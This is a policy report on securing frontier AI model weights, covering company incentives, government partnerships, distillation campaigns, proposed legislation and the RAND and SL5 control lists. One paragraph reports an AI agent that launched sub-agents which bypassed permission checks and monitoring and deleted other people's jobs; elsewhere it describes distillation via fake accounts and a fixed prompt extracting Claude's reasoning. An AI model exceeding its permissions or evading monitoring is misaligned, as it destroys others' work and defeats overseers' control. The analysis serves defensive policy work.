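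Neither company disputed the rating in its published replies. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models required cooperation between government and industry, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Israeli news site ynet noted that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

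The broad finding is credible because Anthropic had already said much the same. In its August risk report, the company said its ASL-3 protections could not stop sophisticated insiders, or states using new chains of unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The exact rating is less certain, because "just below SL3" could mean that a company lacks one minor measure or that an ordinary employee could steal the weights.

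Anthropic also expected protecting its models to get harder. It was adding computers from providers whose security varied, and its models were improving faster than its defences. It also thought that better protection against distillation and misuse would make theft more attractive to rivals and criminals who could no longer get what they wanted through a customer account.

### Why a company may stop short

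A developer can understand all this and still sensibly decide not to pay for more security. Suppose that a set of measures costs $300 million a year, including delays to research, and cuts the yearly chance of theft by a foreign intelligence service from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentives differ:

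| | Loss from a theft | Expected yearly saving | Cost of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $1 billion | $50 million | $300 million |
| Everyone, including the company | $21 billion | $1.05 billion | $300 million |

The measures are worth more than three times their cost to society, but the company would lose $250 million a year by adopting them.

The gap is probably widest for the thieves that governments fear most. A rival that steals a model may take some of the developer's customers, but an intelligence service that uses a stolen model to break into foreign ministries won't. The service will also try to keep the theft secret, so the developer may not even be embarrassed.

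The delay caused by better security may hurt companies more than the expense of equipment or staff. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Rosen also warned that better security would slow companies down.

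Even so, companies have some incentive to protect weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April 2026 and pausing most new features. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Amodei later said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that count means little without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

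The same post also shows how slowly a company can adopt a basic security measure. In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that nobody have standing access to critical systems. Three years later, one of the achievements it listed was "reducing" the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

Anthropic's collective action argument is partly right, because one company's security spending protects society less when a thief can steal from a less protected rival instead. But every developer can use this argument to justify waiting for the others. Anthropic tries to avoid this with conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable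 models can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections.

Neither condition is likely to apply soon. The leading companies are too close together for the first, and the second requires a company to know how good its rivals' security is.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-party approval and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. An inspector with access could test each of them. But according to ai.rud.is, the public version hides the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers, including potential thieves, therefore cannot tell whether two-party approval covers every account or has exceptions.

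Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer to read the redacted parts of a report when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the redactions keep readers from judging the risk. The reviewer must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities but does not need experience in computer security. Anthropic can divide a report among several specialists, so it could give the section on model weights to someone who knows how spies break into networks.

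Sometimes even the company cannot check what happened on its own systems. The August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, Anthropic might not have noticed.

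## 2025 and 2026: partnerships with government and the response to distillation

Anthropic called for cooperation with government, which could give developers things they can't buy, such as classified intelligence about the states that want their models, or a search of government records for a job applicant's ties to a foreign spy service. Mitch and colleagues' 2025 report has a chapter on what the US government could offer developers without regulating them.

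### Intelligence on attackers

Government intelligence can help a company at several levels. An assessment of whether a state is targeting AI developers helps executives decide how much to spend on security. A description of a hacking group's current methods helps managers plan defences, and a list of the internet addresses the group uses lets a security team block them the same day.

Agencies already share some of this information, but people interviewed for the report said that it was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies involved was confusing. One industry expert complained of getting too much technical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. Sending more reports could also cause a busy security team to overlook an important one.

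Mitch and colleagues therefore recommend that the government ask developers what they need and then make one agency their main contact. CAISI is a candidate, but the report suggests CISA or the National Security Agency (NSA) may be better suited to work involving intelligence.

The report gives an example of how this could work. An intelligence agency learns that someone is sending deceptive emails to AI developers' staff. It writes a "tearline", a version of the warning that leaves out secret sources, and the lead agency passes it to the developers. Each developer searches its systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency removes the developers' names and sends the combined results to the intelligence agency, which can then give more details to the developers that the attackers reached.

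The government could also give some employees security clearances. Those employees could then discuss the threat in more depth, but only in secure rooms, and they could not share what they learned with most of their colleagues.

### Tests by government teams and staff vetting

Developers already hire outside teams to try to break into their systems. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to imitate a particular state's methods, and can spend longer on each test. A CISA team once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months. Government teams offer free tests to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and Mitch and colleagues propose extending the offer to frontier developers.

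Developers may be reluctant to let government teams test their security, because a test could expose their research or customers' data, and any weakness it finds could lead to closer government scrutiny. The report suggests starting with joint exercises in which the company's own security staff watch the attack as it happens. There may also be too few testers, since government teams have trouble keeping staff and CISA's team shrank in early 2025.

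The report describes three ways for the government to vet developers' staff:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | A thorough check, followed by continuous monitoring | Open only to US citizens |
| Background check without a clearance | Could cover foreign nationals | Needs new legal powers and procedures |
| Checking names against security databases | The company gets a simple pass or fail | Records may be wrong or out of date |

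The third method resembles the terrorism checks on chemical workers that ended when CFATS lapsed. Those checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical sites. Such checks would be less useful against a researcher with a clean record who decides to sell a model.

Full clearances would be the hardest to introduce, because AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad and the agency that handles clearances already has a backlog. Limiting the checks to the few people who can copy the weights would reduce both problems. For SL3, RAND suggests limiting that access to 20 people, so 15 companies would have at most 300 employees to vet.

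### What developers can use now

By late 2026 some kinds of help were available, while others were still proposals or under discussion.

| Kind of help | Status | Use in protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Government centre for sharing AI threat information | Under discussion in February 2026, with no completion date | None until it opens |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Offers defence contractors free threat intelligence and security tests | Direct, for developers that qualify |
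| CAISI's agreements | More than 40 model assessments by May 2026 | Indirect |
| Sharing among developers | Under way, but limited by fear of antitrust law | Some |
| Government vetting of developers' staff | Proposal | None yet |

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the information-sharing centre and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described its progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the IT industry's own sharing centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing centres. Mitch and colleagues also thought that a group for frontier developers within IT-ISAC could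 work, and warned that a new body might go unused.

Companies can already report AI incidents to CISA under a voluntary playbook that CISA (2025) published in January 2025. But the legal protection for sharing threat information comes from a 2015 law that Congress has kept in force through short extensions. FDD (2026), a US think tank, described an extension that would last only until 30 September 2026. Another think tank, CNAS (2026), noted that the administration's approach to AI threats relies heavily on this law. Company lawyers will be wary of sharing information under a legal protection that may lapse within months.

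CAISI's agreements are further along. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated earlier agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Companies sometimes supply versions with weaker safeguards so testers can look for dangerous abilities. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no permanent legal standing. Executive Order 14409 also deals with access before release.

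These tests examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, not whether a spy could copy its files. But they could help a government decide which of RAND's security levels each model needs, because they show which models would be most useful to a foreign army or a terrorist group.

The NSA's centre comes closest to what Mitch and colleagues propose, but it serves defence contractors, so a developer with no defence work may not qualify. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The memorandum replaced Biden's of October 2024, which also gave instructions to agencies.

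Developers also share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to do so in March 2025, and by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But they shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow sharing about attacks would probably be legal, but that cautious lawyers will hold it back until the government confirms this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such a statement for cybersecurity in 2014, and the article calls for a similar one for AI.

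### How distillation differs from theft

Distillation is a good test of these partnerships because developers and the government both want to stop foreign rivals from doing it, and developers have records of it. Unlike stealing the weights, which yields the whole model after one success, distillation captures only part of a model's ability and requires computing power to train a new one. It also requires repeatedly questioning the original model, often millions of times, which gives the developer a chance to notice and cut off access.

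Anthropic has published the most figures on distillation. In its first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models. In June, it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. A longer report in September named at least seven developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

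| Reported in 2026 | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
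| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | |
| September | Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million, June and July | 273 in one operation |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy customer might make, so checking accounts one at a time would miss much of the activity. At the later peak of almost three million exchanges a day, the average was about 850 per account, which is easier to spot.

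Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, according to Infobae. They then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Written reasoning is more valuable for training than a bare answer because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result.

Anthropic linked Moonshot to a distillation campaign partly through request metadata, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

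The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability a rival gained. Some of Moonshot's traffic consisted of questions from its own customers, which it secretly forwarded to Claude, then presented Claude's answers as its own. That is deceptive whether or not Moonshot also trained on the answers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

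### The April memorandum and what followed

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" to the heads of federal agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. It accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of using fake accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models on an industrial scale. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum did not name the organisations.

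In the memorandum, the administration made four commitments:

- to share information with US companies about who is distilling their models and how
- to help companies coordinate their defences
- to develop best practices with industry
- to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, called the memorandum a meaningful first step but found three gaps in it. The memorandum did not connect distillation with exports of advanced chips, which a rival needs to make use of the copied answers. It did not address Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad. And it did not say which legal powers the government would use against offenders, or how it would enforce them.

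The administration has since acted on some of this, most concretely in a joint advisory of 8 September from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also describes their use of "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests to American models and hide where the requests came from.

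The agencies recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They also recommended comparing activity with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because the Chinese companies spread their requests among them. Their third recommendation was to "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. This could work, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

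Security teams can act on advice like this, which people interviewed for the RAND report had said was lacking. The advisory's evidence is less convincing. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 might explain why those models are on the list, but they don't explain the dates. The main accusation could still be right, but the mistake makes it harder to accept the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy without more evidence.

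China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called distillation a neutral method used worldwide and accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers had disclosed that they distil Chinese models.

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November, addresses the second gap that IAPS identified. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the developers' own defences. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same person expected the chip rule to cause further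 delay. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said he expected the defences to slow updates to existing models in the near term, and the limits on computing power to matter more for training new ones.

Strong defences on one model can lead attackers to target another. Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

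The government has not published comparable warnings about the theft of weights, perhaps because it has less information about such thefts. Distillation leaves records in the developer's systems and reduces the developer's sales, so the developer has evidence and a reason to share it. A developer whose weights are stolen may have no evidence of the theft and no reason to report it.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

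Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. Just Security suggested in the spring that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged lawmakers to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

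Despite its title, the bill is about distillation, which it calls "model extraction attacks". It would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would identify the foreign organisations responsible and the services that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It would report to Congress 30 days later, update the findings every year for three years, and publish a list of attackers.
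3. A government committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.
4. The president could also freeze their assets, but would not have to.

The bill would also set up a confidential channel for developers to voluntarily send information to the Commerce Department, and would require the department to publish best practices. It would not require developers to improve their own security.

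The bill's main additions to the April memorandum are deadlines and named penalties. The administration can already put companies on the Entity List, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to do so. But the bill would require officials to investigate, publish names and hold a vote, so Congress could see whether they had acted. Just Security defends leaving the sanctions to the president, because the US could then offer to withhold them if a company stopped.

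IAPS supports the bill but would change four things. The bill does not address the antitrust and privacy rules that discourage companies from sharing information. It does not expressly allow the Commerce Department to share its findings with other agencies, which might need them to decide on sanctions. It does not stop federal agencies from using models made by the companies it targets. It also does not classify distillation attacks as trade secret theft, a classification that would make another sanctions law available.

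The first two changes would help any partnership, including one against the theft of weights. The last is more doubtful because answers that a company sells to the public are hard to call secret, although the hidden reasoning that Alibaba allegedly extracted is a better candidate. Under the change IAPS proposes, once the government identified an organisation, the law would treat it as connected to significant trade secret theft, so nobody would have to decide in each case whether the extracted material was secret.

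### Fraud, breach of contract or ordinary use

Distillation itself is not illegal, according to a Reuters article published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A rival that distils a model without permission breaks the developer's terms of use, which are a private contract. US officials warned Chinese regulators in July that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators said they were open to acting against such theft but made no firm promise.

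Critics object that the bill relies too much on those terms, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). Each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time, so a private company could in effect decide what conduct leads to federal sanctions. The critics want the bill to cover only organisations that deliberately use fraudulent accounts and systematically extract a model's abilities. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each organisation on the list, and protection for open-source development and safety research.

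Fraud is a better basis for a law than a breach of one company's terms. It is easier to prove that someone opened thousands of accounts under false names than that they intended to train a rival model, and a researcher who studies Claude's answers through an honest account would not be breaking such a law. A public summary of the evidence would let outsiders catch errors like the wrong dates in the September advisory.

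Congress has not settled on a definition of a distillation attack. A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A definition based on fraud would not cover a rival that bought access under its own name and trained on the model's answers. The developer would then have to close the account or sue for breach of contract.

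## 2026: lists of controls detailed enough to audit

Standards for protecting the weights themselves were further along. In 2026, RAND and the SL5 Task Force rewrote two of RAND's five security levels as lists of numbered controls. Both lists are based on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of them.

### How a catalogue becomes an overlay

NIST wrote SP 800-53 for organisations of every kind, so many of its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay adapts these controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the people who write an overlay can select controls, change their wording, add guidance and fill in the blanks.

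One control in the catalogue, SC-7(10) "Prevent Exfiltration", requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for it as often as it chooses. This could apply to a hospital as well as an AI developer. NIST (2026) adapted the control in a draft outline for organisations that use predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for the weights of frontier models.

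| Version | What it protects | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Any information | Prevents exfiltration and tests for it |
| NIST's outline for predictive AI | Training data and details of the model | Stops attackers from extracting information through the application; tests more often if the data is sensitive |
| SL5 Standard | Weights of the models the company selects | Installs hardware that caps how much data can leave the system holding the weights |

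The SL5 version includes a device that an auditor can find and test. The cap should also work when nobody notices the theft. But Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure for the cap, and they list the right threshold as an open question. An auditor could confirm that a company's cap works, but would have no agreed figure for judging whether it is low enough.

Suppose a company wants the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take at least five years and assumes, as RAND advised, that a copy a tenth of that size would be good enough for a thief. The company could then let at most about 110 megabytes of data out each day, or some 18 million words. That limit would allow 18,000 words a day for each of 1,000 researchers, but it would be very little for thousands of AI agents that write and test code around the clock.

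The main user Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a developer close to automating its research, so this conflict is serious. They suggest deleting a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the protected system. The model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out.

### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised cybercriminals and insiders. It addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. The 2024 report recommended 167 measures for all five levels together.

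RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. A developer that started on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. That schedule may be optimistic for some controls, given Anthropic's slow progress on standing access.

RAND's list also lets assessors describe a company's security more precisely. The December report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, but an assessor using the list could name the missing controls, at least to the company and its regulator.

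### What SL5 requires years in advance

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. Developers, chip makers, data centre operators and national security specialists take part, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The people thanked in the standard include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though being thanked does not imply that they endorse all of it.

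The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It contains 43 controls, ten of which mainly refer to another NIST publication on supply chains. Thiergart and colleagues chose controls that take years to prepare, so a company that adopted all 43 would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already in place.

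**Facilities.** The company would keep its weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site. The enclaves would sit inside a larger company network with no connection to the outside world. The rooms would follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets, with soundproofed walls, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Windows would be banned unless safety codes require them.

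The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. All this would be hard to add to a finished data centre. The industry is building quickly, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

**Hardware.** Data would stay encrypted until it was inside the AI chip. The chip would run only approved code and block its host computer from reading its memory, so an intruder who controlled the host could not copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current products. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

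Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from leaking data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. Chip makers have to add security features before they finalise a design, so developers have to request those features years before they can buy the chips.

**Staff.** Every job would get one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and the company would rescreen them every 13 to 18 months. Those at the third level or above would also report foreign contacts. Only people at the top level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

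Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states, because a company can use only sources it can legally access. They have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, or how much monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois allow.

These controls would slow research. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code would first have to pass tests and be digitally signed. Staff could not make video calls in the secure rooms. Any data leaving an enclave in amounts above the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives.

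The rule on drives might prevent a developer from training one model across several data centres. Microsoft already links distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train this way, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative alternative, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and someone delivers drives every day to synchronise the copies.

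### Data centres that only run finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, describes SL5 facilities that would run trained models but not train them. The design splits the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. The most critical components would have as few features as possible, and engineers would check them using mathematical proof.

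In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now says that companies or governments could build SL5 data centres with proven technology. Both statements can be right, because the new design does much less than an ordinary AI data centre. It has limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

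An intelligence agency that uses the same model for a year could probably accept those limits, but a company that updates a public chatbot every week could not. Such a facility would also protect only the copy of the model inside it, not the copy at the developer's training site.

### What NIST and the NSA have produced

NIST has its own plans to write overlays for AI, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced in August 2025. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. None yet covers the weights of frontier models.

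NIST had planned to issue the first two drafts, an overview and the overlay for predictive AI, by the end of June 2026. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), updated on 20 October, lists no draft after the January outline. The project's new name follows an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

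The overlay for developers is the most likely to help protect weights, but it could be too weak. The January outline assumes that a breach would do moderate harm and that the organisation already has NIST's controls for that level, rather than the stricter high-impact set that FAI recommends. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may change it.

The outline also suggests that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. That makes sense for software that predicts machine breakdowns, but it would be a bad assumption for a frontier developer, whose unreleased model may be its most valuable one.

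Guo and Tomlinson's draft of July 2026 deals more directly with model theft, which it names as a major threat, but it gives only basic recommendations and leaves detailed guidelines for later. Tomlinson works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the draft is part of the work on data centre standards that the AI Action Plan called for. The draft covers the computing systems, while a separate project will cover buildings, staff and suppliers.

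The NSA must also write guidance. House bill H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), proposed an "AI Security Playbook" against technology theft. SC Media reported in *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* that the playbook was expected to address the theft of weights and insider threats. Congress enacted a version of this proposal on 18 December 2025 as Section 6601 of the annual defence act.

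Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the NSA's director to write and update guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). The NSA must therefore produce the playbook that had previously only been proposed, but the section places no duty on developers. The agency may classify the guidance, which would let it describe the methods of foreign intelligence services but would prevent people without clearances from reading it or judging its quality.

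### Cost and lead time

Few estimates of what all this would cost are public. The largest, from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is tens of billions of dollars to build full-scale SL5 data centres. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, coordinated by the White House, in which agencies would work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security services. The government would own the data centres and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

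Nevo recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not do the main training. These sites could be used to test the technology and train staff. They could also be used in an emergency to protect a model that turned out, after training, to be critical to national security.

Other parts of the programme would help even if nobody built the large sites. The government would share technology that protects chips from tampering, and fund tools that prove software free of certain flaws. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack the most important AI systems with the methods a hostile state would use.

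Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both want the country to have the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. This would hinder research less at first, because companies could develop the tools now and accept the restrictions only when a model justified them. But someone would still have to pay early for buildings and chips that meet SL5, even though that level of security might never be needed.

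A security programme costing tens of billions of dollars would be large for one company but less so for the whole industry. IAPS reports that the companies building data centres in the US plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly for AI. If they invested $300 billion in a year, a $30 billion programme would equal a tenth of that.

SL3 should be far cheaper. RAND's 2024 benchmark called for a security team of at least two dozen people. Assuming each person costs $500,000 a year, a team of 24 would cost $12 million a year. Equipment and outside tests would add to that, but delays to research, such as Anthropic's training pause, would probably cost much more.

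### Who would check

Under the draft SL5 Standard, a company's chief security officer or site security manager would certify its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The arrangement is weak because the person who certifies the rooms may also be responsible for having them ready on time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check what a company claims about its safety and security. They would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. Model theft is one of the risks they would cover. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how far readers can rely on the result.

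| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended now for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access and a wider view of the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

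The differences matter because a company could show an auditor a well-guarded server while a forgotten copy of the weights sat elsewhere. An AAL-1 audit that relied on the company's own inventory could miss that copy. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find it, but still could not rule out that the company had deliberately hidden a copy.

An audit's findings can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding about where a company keeps its model weights would lapse if the company moved them to a new cloud provider. They recommend periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automatic monitoring in between. Guo and Tomlinson also think occasional checks do not suit AI data centres, and call for automated, real-time logs.

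Auditors would see the details that a thief wants. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

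Few firms have the expertise to test defences against state attackers, and some of them help write the standards. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked specifications for top-tier simulated attacks as the second most cost-effective AI security priority. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a security firm that could gain business from such specifications, and two of the firm's staff are also listed in the SL5 Standard's acknowledgments. Such firms' knowledge is useful, but a separate body should decide which tests are acceptable.

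### Is the detail worth having?

A short control can be almost impossible to violate. In one, RAND tells organisations to encrypt model weights and "restrict access to authorized personnel only". A company could meet the access requirement by authorising 500 people. The SL5 Standard leaves less room for such loose compliance and shows which items take years to prepare.

As with other prescriptive rules, a company can complete the list and still be insecure. A company that implemented 260 of RAND's 262 controls could report a score of 99%, yet an attacker might need only one of the two gaps. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise. The best protection against this is to have testers make realistic attempts to steal the weights, because they can use routes that the list leaves out.

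Some controls will go out of date faster than others. The SL5 Standard relies on 1992 guidance about signals that leak from equipment, but its age matters little because the physics has not changed. The standard's comments on particular chips may need revising with each new generation. Guo and Tomlinson observe that organisations often adopt AI hardware and software faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them. A list that prescribes a particular product therefore needs an owner with the money to keep revising it, which a first draft from a non-profit group is not guaranteed to have.

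Publishing detailed lists helps attackers a little. A thief who reads the SL5 Standard learns that a company following it will cap outgoing data, and may look for a way to smuggle out a drive instead. But states capable of SL5-class operations would probably expect such defences, and publication lets outside researchers find mistakes in the lists.

The effect on competition is a bigger concern at SL5 than at SL3. Only a very large customer can persuade a chip maker to change a design, and few companies can afford shielded buildings. Staff at the leading developers also helped write the standard. A government that applied it to every AI company would protect those developers from smaller rivals. Applying it only to the few models that states would make it a top priority to steal would avoid most of that harm.

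Smaller companies can use lighter guidance, such as the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which recommends controls based on a user's answers about their system.

### Which lists bind anyone

None of these lists binds a developer by itself. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have no power to impose theirs, and NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like.

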